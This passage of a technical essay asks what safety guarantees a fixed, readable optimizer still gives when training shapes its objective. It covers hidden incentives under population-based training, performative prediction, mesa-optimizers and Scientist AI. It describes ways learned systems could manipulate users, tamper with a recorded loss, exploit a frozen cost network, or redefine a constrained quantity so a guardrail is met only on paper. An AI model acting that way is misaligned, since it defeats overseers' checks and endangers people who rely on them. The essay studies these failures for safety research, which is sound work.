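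Krueger and colleagues identified two ways this can happen. One is that an outer loop can optimize over a longer period than the inner one. To isolate this effect, they replaced PBT with a standard reinforcement-learning outer loop trained to maximize the sum of the last T rewards. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

But PBT caused failures even at T = 1, where its time horizon is no longer than the inner learner's. The group attributes this to a correlation between a learner's present behaviour and the situation its past behaviour created. In one of their examples, five agents are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so PBT copies it over another agent. In the next round, the original defector faces the result of its own defection and earns −0.5, less than the agents that kept cooperating. Defectors have difficulty taking over because their advantage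 lasts only one round at a time.

Correlation can cause failure without any outer loop. The group tested Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, again with no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. Whenever such an agent switched to defecting, its reward soon fell from 0.5 to −0.5, which lowered its estimate for defecting and made cooperation look just as good. The agent learned to cooperate only if it started with its previous move set to cooperation and a bad experience of defecting already in memory. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

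None of these learners needed to foresee anything. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. Selection for later reward can produce that number, but the number doesn't represent the next round. The experiments therefore give clear evidence that a learner can have influence without choosing to, and they show that reading the inner loss isn't enough to rule that influence out.

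The same applies to local supervision if a developer repeatedly selects finished models by their final accuracy, because that selection is also an outer loop.

### Swapping environments, and a recommender where it failed

Krueger's group proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. After every step, it rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that sacrifices its score then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. If there are more learners than steps between outer updates, no learner returns to a copy before PBT compares the learners.

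In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to close to the level seen without PBT. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, Q-learning passed every time.

They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network learns to predict which article a user will click, and its prediction determines which article appears at the top. Showing an article to a user increases that user type's interest in the topic. It also changes how often users of that type return, depending on how much they like what they see. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable.

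The group compared 20 recommenders trained with PBT, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, with 20 trained without it, and repeated the comparison 20 times. PBT improved accuracy, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

More accurate recommenders might change their users more for other reasons, so the group also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. PBT changed users more than ordinary training did above 60% accuracy but less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the effect. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it can't show how much they do in reality. The results also held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

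Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes here. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the audience diverge, so a recommender that suits one copy may not suit the next. In the unit tests, however, every copy always rewarded the same behaviour.

### Predictions that are stable and predictions chosen for their effects

The two routes can be distinguished exactly using terms from *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that change what they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that result from using it. They call a model *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is scored on the data that result from its own use.

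One of their examples, a biased coin, reduces to the following case. Someone forecasts that an event has probability q, and the forecast makes its true probability P(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q. The expected squared error is P(1 − q)² + (1 − P)q², and its derivative is

$$2\,(q-P)+P'(q)\,(1-2q)$$

where P′(q) = 0.2 measures the forecast's effect on the event. A stop-gradient on P removes the second term, so training settles where q = P. This happens at 0.75, the stable forecast. Retraining on the latest outcomes leads there too. Starting at 0.5, the forecasts go to 0.7, 0.74, 0.748 and on towards 0.75.

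With both terms, training settles at q = 0.833, the optimal forecast. The event then has a probability of only 0.767, so the forecast is wrong, but its expected error is 0.183, lower than the 0.188 for the accurate forecast of 0.75. By overstating the probability, the forecaster makes the event more certain and therefore easier to predict.

A *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to an honest forecast, does not solve this problem. The theory behind such rules assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a class of rules that avoids it in a simple model with audits. *Incentivizing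 honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that if a forecast's effects are bounded, some scoring rule makes the highest-scoring forecast for a yes-or-no event as accurate as desired. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this.

Training with a stop-gradient is thus meant to find a stable solution, which may not be optimal. In the earlier quadratic example where every candidate had to equal 1, the minimum learned with stop-gradients, 3.804, is performatively stable, meaning that no other b would do better if the candidates that 3.804 produces stayed fixed. The minimum learned with full gradients, 3.241, is optimal because those gradients include the effect of b on the candidates. Here the optimal value was also nearer the right answer, 1, so stability does not guarantee a good surface. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*,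 Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) make the same point about deployed models, whose stable versions can have a much higher loss than the best available.

There can also be several stable predictions. Oesterheld's group give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers respond to the forecast, and the true probability becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

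The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate once readers have reacted. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the resulting probability, a first forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and one above 0.6 leads to 0.9. The first forecast therefore determines whether a run on the bank is unlikely or likely, although training never favoured either outcome. Choosing a forecaster for its squared error would be worse, because its best forecast is 1, which makes the run 94.6% likely.

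Accuracy alone would not reveal which kind of forecaster someone had. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider this difference for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. They prefer an oracle with a stop-gradient because it reports what it believes and doesn't choose among stable answers to improve its own score. They still think it safest to ask only about things the oracle can't influence. Citing Krueger's group, they also warn that a search that scores learning algorithms by total loss over an episode would favour those that get around the stop-gradient.

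### Does a narrow, fixed loss deserve worry?

Researchers disagree about whether all optimizers are worrying or only those with objectives that concern the wider world. The dispute arose over *mesa-optimizers*, trained networks that themselves search for something that scores well. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) found that small Transformers trained on regression problems do something very like gradient descent on a squared error as they process their input. In an online discussion, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, the commenter davidad took this as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought it meaningless to call something an optimizer if it can't switch to a different objective.

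A hand-written optimizer meets that requirement, since gradient descent will lower any differentiable function it receives. The dispute over these systems is therefore about the objective. One participant argued that most functions are safe to optimize, and that the danger comes from objectives that rate outputs by their consequences in the world. The x·sin(x) system is safe by this standard, because its outer loss doesn't depend on anything that happens after the program returns its answer.

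The opposing argument is that training could produce a network whose goal is a low recorded loss, since a computer has to store the loss somewhere. Wei Dai suggested this in the comments on *Partial Agency*. Such a network would answer questions well until it became capable enough to alter the record or the label. Its goal would not need to involve any later question, so short-sightedness would not prevent the tampering. Another commenter replied that this goal requires a complicated model of the computer, and that training should find simpler goals first. The response was that simpler goals would score worse, given varied enough data and enough training.

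Dai's scenario requires choice, since the network has to represent the record and act to change it. None of the experiments above shows a network doing this. The scenario also doesn't depend on training through an optimizer, and could apply to any sufficiently capable predictor. For a system like the x·sin(x) one, the narrow loss is a good reason not to worry about effects beyond the answer, although the energy can still be misleading.

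That reason weakens if the outer loss includes wider outcomes. Suppose a developer trains a recommender's energy on how often users return over the next month, instead of on the accuracy of one prediction. Training can then reward slopes leading to recommendations that change the user, even though the inner optimizer and its code stay the same.

Memory across queries can also create an incentive to steer. A language model that updates its weights while reading one document, and then discards the updates, gets credit only for effects within that document. If it kept the updates from one user to the next, and training measured the loss over many users, it could get credit for effects on one user that lowered the loss on later users. Clearing the model's own memory does not always prevent this. In both of Krueger's unit tests, the environment held the memory, as the agent's last move in one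 and the variance of the next number in the other.

A model's effects on the world can create such a memory even when the developer didn't intend one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The outcome becomes part of the next round of training data. If the bank only retrains its model on the new data, the model moves towards a stable prediction. If the bank runs several models on separate groups of customers and keeps copying whichever has been most accurate, it has built the outer loop that made short-sighted learners cooperate.

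## Whether a fixed, readable optimizer still gives a safety guarantee

Some safety researchers recommend hand-written optimizers because people can read the objective and the update rule. If a network instead learns its own way of searching for good answers, its developers may not know what it searches for. Training the network through a hand-written optimizer weakens this argument, because the outer loss then shapes what the optimizer works on. Some guarantees still hold, depending on what training could change.

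### The case for building the optimizer in

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer and suggested "hard-coded optimization" as one way to make mesa-optimizers less likely. Engineers write the optimization algorithm, and the network supplies only the objective. The paper measures the power of a search by how many times it can halve the space of options. Suppose a task needs 20 halvings, enough to pick one option out of about a million. If a built-in planner does 18 of them, learning a second search inside the network to do the other two would improve performance little. The argument is weaker for tasks where more search always helps, because a learned search could still add to the built-in one.

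Hard-coding also lets engineers train the objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues describe how ordinary training selects a system that optimizes:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

O_base is the objective used in training, O_mesa is the objective that the trained system uses, and π_θ is the resulting policy. O_mesa affects selection only through the policy, so any objective that leads to good behaviour in training can be selected. One proposal is to train a model to predict O_base and give that model to a powerful hand-written optimizer. Training would then favour good predictions "even if a bad prediction would result in a good policy".

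In one of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A system that values button presses and one that values lamp light press the button equally often, so their actions don't reveal which one they value. But the reward arrives only after the delay, so a model that has to predict the reward can learn that it comes from the lamp. Hubinger's group warn that such a model can still be wrong in situations unlike its training data, so the method doesn't guarantee a safe objective.

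Other alignment researchers have called hard-coded optimization "transparency via architecture". They argue that if searching at test time improves performance, engineers will want to build it in anyway, and that once a good search is built in, learning another would improve performance less. They accept that this approach doesn't rule out learned optimization, and they would combine it with other safety measures.

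In slides on "objective-driven AI", LeCun (2023) proposes an architecture of this kind. A perception module represents the current state of the world, a world model predicts where actions lead, and a planner searches for the actions that minimize two objectives. The task objective measures distance from the goal, and the guardrail objective consists of immutable terms meant to ensure safety. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a similarly divided cost module, with a hard-wired cost for immediate harm, such as damage to the machine, and a trainable critic that predicts future values of that cost. LeCun still favours this kind of planning in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he describes specifying a target state and using optimization to find the actions that lead to it.

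Bengio's proposal avoids giving the trained model goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. A world model generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Both include uncertainty in their outputs. The paper suggests using the system as a guardrail for other AI agents.

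### Testing the premises

The safety argument for a readable optimizer has three premises: people know the optimizer, they know its objective, and the output is what that objective favours. If all three are true, anyone who understands the objective can tell what kind of output to expect.

Training through a fixed optimizer leaves its update rule unchanged, so people still know the optimizer. But after training, they may be able to read the objective's formula without knowing what its value measures. For example, ½(y − b)² is a squared distance from b, and training through five steps put b at 2.442 when the right answer was 1. If another part of the network supplies b as a "target", training learns the inner data, and the formula's minimum can be anywhere. Test-time-training layers learn their inner data this way, and some worked about as well after retraining with gradient ascent. If the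 whole objective is a neural network, people can't tell much about where its minimum is even from the formula.

The objective alone may not determine the output if the starting point is learned. The starting point can keep a short run from reaching the minimum, or determine which of two equal minima the optimizer reaches. When the optimizer adapts a network's weights, a suitable starting point can in principle make one gradient step compute almost anything. Learned layers after the optimizer can also turn its answer into a different output.

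Hubinger and colleagues use the term *suboptimality alignment* for systems that work only because their optimization is flawed. In their example, a cleaning robot wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning up dirt destroys it. The robot cleans well until it corrects that belief. The five-step quadratic is an example with a hand-written optimizer, because a better solver would make its answer worse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the general problem as Goodhart's law, where optimizing an imperfect measure serves the real goal at first but works against it beyond some point.

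Hubinger's group cite Universal Planning Networks, the robot planners from the first section, as an example of built-in optimization. The networks' optimizer is hand-written, but training selects their objective indirectly, by comparing the plan it produces with an expert's actions. They therefore lack the directly trained objective that was supposed to make a hand-written optimizer safer.

The table lists what training might change and what we can still conclude. In the first two rows, the fixed objective curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum.

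| What training can change | What no longer follows | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The start, with the optimizer run to convergence | Nothing | The answer is the objective's minimum, whatever the start |
| The start, with only a few steps | The answer is near the minimum | With small enough steps, the answer scores no worse than the start |
| The start, when a fixed objective has several minima | The objective explains which minimum the system returns | A converged answer is a stationary point of the fixed objective |
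| The data or targets in a fixed formula | The minimum is where the formula's name suggests | Each step follows the formula's slope for the learned data |
| The whole objective | A lower value means a better answer | The optimizer sought a minimum of the learned objective |
| The cost, but neither the constraints nor what their variables mean | A lower cost means a better answer | A correct solver's answer satisfies the constraints |
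| The constraints themselves | The answer respects the intended limits | The answer respects the learned limits |
| The estimates that the constraints use | The real quantities are within their limits | The estimated quantities are within their limits |
| Layers after the optimizer | The output is the optimizer's answer | Guarantees about the answer, but not about the output |

The guarantee for a wholly learned objective is very weak, since that objective may not even have a minimum.

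The guarantee in the first row is much stronger, and a program can check it without knowing how the system was trained. In the earlier tests, dividing the remaining gradient by the curvature only estimated the distance to the minimum. If the curvature is at least μ everywhere, dividing the gradient by μ gives a guaranteed upper limit on that distance. But the check doesn't show whether the minimum is a good answer.

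### Constraints that hold whatever the cost

Suppose a planner chooses a steering command u, the learned cost is −3u, and a fixed constraint requires u ≤ 1. Minimizing the cost alone would increase u without limit, but a solver that enforces the constraint returns 1. However training changes the cost, a correct solver will never return more than 1. The program can also check each command against the limit before using it, which takes far less computation than solving the problem and catches solver errors that break the limit.

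A guardrail that is only a term in the objective gives less protection than a hard constraint. Suppose the learned cost is −3u and the guardrail adds 5 for each unit by which u exceeds 1. Beyond that limit, the total cost has a slope of −3 + 5 = 2, so the minimum stays at u = 1. If training steepens the learned cost to −6u, the slope beyond the limit becomes −1, and the optimizer goes past the limit even though the guardrail hasn't changed. LeCun's slides describe guardrails as terms of the objective, so making them immutable is not enough. The designer also has to limit how steep the learned terms can become, or turn the guardrails into hard constraints.

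A solver may stop before it satisfies its hard constraints, or there may be no answer that satisfies them all, so the program needs a safe fallback. Training must also be unable to change the limits. In an OptNet layer, earlier parts of the network can supply the constraints as well as the cost. If a limit of 3 gave a lower outer loss than a limit of 1, training could raise the limit, and the solver's answer could then satisfy the new limit while exceeding the original.

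It is harder to make sure that the constrained variables keep their meaning. Suppose a car's planner must stay at least 2 metres from parked cars, and a learned perception module estimates the distance. The outer loss compares the car's path with those of human drivers, who pass at 1 metre. Let the estimate be the real distance plus a learned error c, and let the planner pass as close as the constraint allows. The real distance is then 2 − c, and the outer loss is

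$$\tfrac12\big((2-c)-1\big)^2$$

which is zero at c = 1. Training through the planner therefore makes the perception module overestimate the distance by a metre. The constraint is fixed, the solver is correct and every planned path satisfies the constraint, but the car passes at 1 metre.

If the perception module learns from measured distances instead, and the planner's gradient never reaches it, c settles at 0. The car keeps its distance of 2 metres and the imitation loss stays at 0.5. That loss shows the developer that the constraint conflicts with how the human drivers drive. Training through the planner would have hidden the conflict by changing what "distance" meant.

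A limit on the steering command itself avoids this problem if the solver's output goes straight to the steering motor, because training then can't change what the command means. If a learned layer sits in between and doubles every command, the solver's output can stay within a limit of 1 while the motor receives 2.

### When the planner exploits an immutable cost

Some criticism of LeCun's design applies even if nobody trains through the planner. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects first to what the immutable cost might contain. LeCun's paper mentions hunger, pain and curiosity. An AI with a cost for low battery charge might work out that people could refuse to recharge it, and then seek enough control to recharge itself. The danger would come from the AI faithfully pursuing a readable objective.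 A reviewer therefore has to work out what pursuing an objective leads to, which can be much harder than reading it.

LeCun's paper also suggests costs that would make an AI kind, such as a low cost when nearby people are happy. Since it gives few details, Byrnes works out one possible version. People score video frames on questions like "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?", a network learns to predict the scores, and engineers freeze the network and put it inside the immutable cost.

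The frozen network will then have to score situations unlike any that people scored, and the trainable critic will have to estimate the costs of plans unlike any the AI has tried. Because the planner searches for low costs, it tends to find cases where either is wrong. In Byrnes's toy example, an AI that enjoys films of happy people starts editing its own films and discovers that certain strange textures make the frozen network give abnormally good scores. The planner can therefore exploit the frozen network even though training can't change it.

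Training through the planner can correct such errors, but it can also introduce new ones that lower the outer loss, as with the parked cars. Separate training teaches a cost or prediction to match what it is supposed to measure, but leaves errors that the planner can exploit.

A developer can get some of both benefits by repeatedly retraining the model on the measured results of the planner's own plans, much as Amos and Yarats did for simulated walking and running. If no gradient passes through the planner, the model improves where the planner would have exploited it but isn't rewarded for useful mistakes. The retraining works only for plans that are safe to try. Byrnes worries most about an AI that can invent new technology and consider actions unlike anything in history, and a developer can't safely measure the results of those actions.

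LeCun's defenders can reply that nobody has a reliable way to write a good objective for any powerful AI. A separate cost module at least lets engineers find the objective and replace it without retraining everything else. Byrnes partly agrees, since he thinks the architecture could lead to controllable AI if someone worked out what to put in the cost. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to his essay, suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections.

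But the cost module is only as reliable as its inputs, which come from the learned perception module and world model. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that the system should learn a representation that leaves out details it can't predict. If a child's next movement is hard to predict, the representation might leave out something the guardrail needs. He also describes "collapse", in which the encoder makes prediction trivial by ignoring its input and always producing the same output. A guardrail that received this output would assign every situation the same cost.

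The planner's starting point may also be learned. Slides by LeCun (2022) describe training a fast policy to copy the planner's best actions, then using the policy to start later searches. Because the policy is trained to match the planner's answer, training doesn't directly reward it for steering the planner to a different one. The policy could still make an arbitrary choice permanent. If the routes to the left and right of an obstacle are equally good and the policy has learned to suggest the left, the planner may keep improving the left route, which then becomes the policy's next training example.

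### Training a predictor without rewarding its effects

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent answer to how the learned part of such a system should be trained. In the paper's version of Scientist AI, the Predictor estimates how likely one statement is to be true given others. Its training loss must have the Bayesian posterior as its only minimum, meaning the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and dataset. The loss, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the Predictor must not depend on the consequences of deploying its answers. This excludes the kind of outer loop that made short-sighted learners cooperate in the previous section.

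The Predictor can answer a question directly or with help from an Explainer, a second learned model that proposes intermediate statements. The Predictor estimates the probabilities of those statements, and the program averages over them. During training, gradients reach the Predictor through these estimates. Although this program isn't an optimizer that minimizes an energy, it raises the same question of whether intermediate quantities keep their meaning when training sends gradients through them.

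Suppose the question is whether a pump will overheat, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the pipe is blocked". The first row of the table gives the correct probabilities.

| | Pipe is blocked | Overheats if blocked | Overheats if not blocked | Pump overheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 |
| False explanation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |

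A loss on the final answer alone can't distinguish them, but the loss that Bengio and colleagues require would, because at its minimum every answer has to match the posterior, including the answer about the pipe. Hubinger's group had the idea of training a quantity on what it is supposed to measure, and this loss does that for every statement the Predictor might use. In practice, limited computation will leave the Predictor some distance from that minimum.

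Bengio's group also suggest a use for stop-gradients. They divide the loss into two parts:

$$J(Q)=J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};D)+J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big)$$

Q_past is the Predictor's beliefs about the dataset D and what caused it, Q_future is its predictions of later events, and sg is a stop-gradient. The stop-gradient lets the predictions use the beliefs but prevents errors in the predictions from changing those beliefs. The car's developer could do the same by putting a stop-gradient between perception and planner and training perception on measured distances. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether their construction satisfies the strictest version of their requirement.

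That version, *consequence-invariance*, requires roughly that training not depend on which of several equivalent futures comes about. In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step. If the deployed forecaster gives "up" a probability between a quarter and three quarters, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't stop the forecaster from pushing the number towards any value. A consequence-invariant forecaster that favoured "up" at 3 would have to favour "down" equally at −3, and likewise for every other mirror-image pair of positions. It therefore couldn't push the number towards 5 from every position, because that would mean favouring "up" at both 3 and −3. But it could still push the number towards 0 from both sides, as the paper acknowledges.

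The safety theorem in the paper gives a bound instead of certainty:

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\ \le\ C\cdot R$$

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of the loss before training has favoured any of them, and C limits how much training can increase that fraction. As an illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R and C are small because serious deliberate harm would take many coordinated errors, which should be rare, and a training signal that ignores consequences does not directly favour them. The bound does not cover mistakes from lack of data, misuse by people or interactions between Predictors.

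It also doesn't rule out an optimizer that training has produced inside the Predictor's own weights. Bengio and colleagues accept that such an optimizer could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, but argue that it would have to reveal its goals in the explanations or make coordinated errors, which would raise the loss.

A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm by more than a set amount. The program can enforce this threshold exactly, but the harm estimate is learned, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. This makes an independent check valuable. *AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification and operational controls, not a replacement for them.

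### What a known bottleneck still provides

A hand-written optimizer limits how the system computes its answer, even if the outer loss has shaped everything the optimizer works on. It evaluates the objective a known number of times, and only the candidate and any optimizer state, such as momentum, pass from one step to the next. In the x·sin(x) system, the candidate is a single number. If training produced a learned search that ran across the ten steps, all its intermediate results would have to fit into that number, usually 32 bits. Hubinger and colleagues argue that learned optimization is more likely in systems that can save information and return to it later, so a small candidate should make it less likely.

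The protection a fixed, readable optimizer gives depends on the size of the candidate it updates. An Energy-Based Transformer's candidate has tens of thousands of numbers for each token it predicts, and in language models that train as they read, the candidate is the weights of whole layers. Both have plenty of room to store intermediate results. Even with a tiny candidate, the network could still run a search within one evaluation of the objective, although its depth limits how long that search can be.

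A known optimizer is also easier to inspect and change. Engineers can record every candidate and run the tests described earlier. They can also add a new speed limit as a constraint without retraining. An ordinary network that goes straight from camera image to steering command has nowhere to add such a constraint.

The strongest objection is that readable labels can give false confidence. Reviewers who read "distance at least 2 metres" in the code and confirm that every plan satisfies it might approve the car that passes at 1 metre. If the network were unreadable, they would have to measure the distance on the road.

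### What a designer would have to document

A designer who wants to base a safety claim on the optimizer should therefore document how the rest of the system was trained. The record should cover at least the following:

1. **Where the outer loss had influence.** List every part that its gradient reached, including the start, the objective, the inner data, the constraints, the perception modules and any layers after the optimizer. Say whether anyone chose among finished models by the same loss.
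2. **What the other parts learned from.** For each estimate that the objective or a constraint uses, give the measurements it trained on and its error on inputs that the planner itself produces.
3. **The optimizer's settings.** Give the number of steps, the step size and the start in training and in use, and the results when these change.
4. **Evidence of convergence, if the claim depends on it.** Give the minimum curvature and the largest remaining gradient that the program accepts.
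5. **The source and meaning of each constraint.** Say who set the limit, whether any learned layer separates the constrained variable from the physical quantity, and what the program does if it finds no valid answer.
6. **Memory.** Say what the system keeps from one query to the next, and whether training rewarded effects on later queries.

For the car, this record could support the claim that the steering command never exceeds its limit, as long as the command goes straight to the motor. A claim about the distance to parked cars would also need a limit on how much the perception module overestimates that distance. If the module never received the planner's gradient and its estimates were at most 0.2 metres too high on the developer's test roads, requiring an estimated distance of 2.2 metres would keep the planned path at least 2 metres from parked cars on similar roads.
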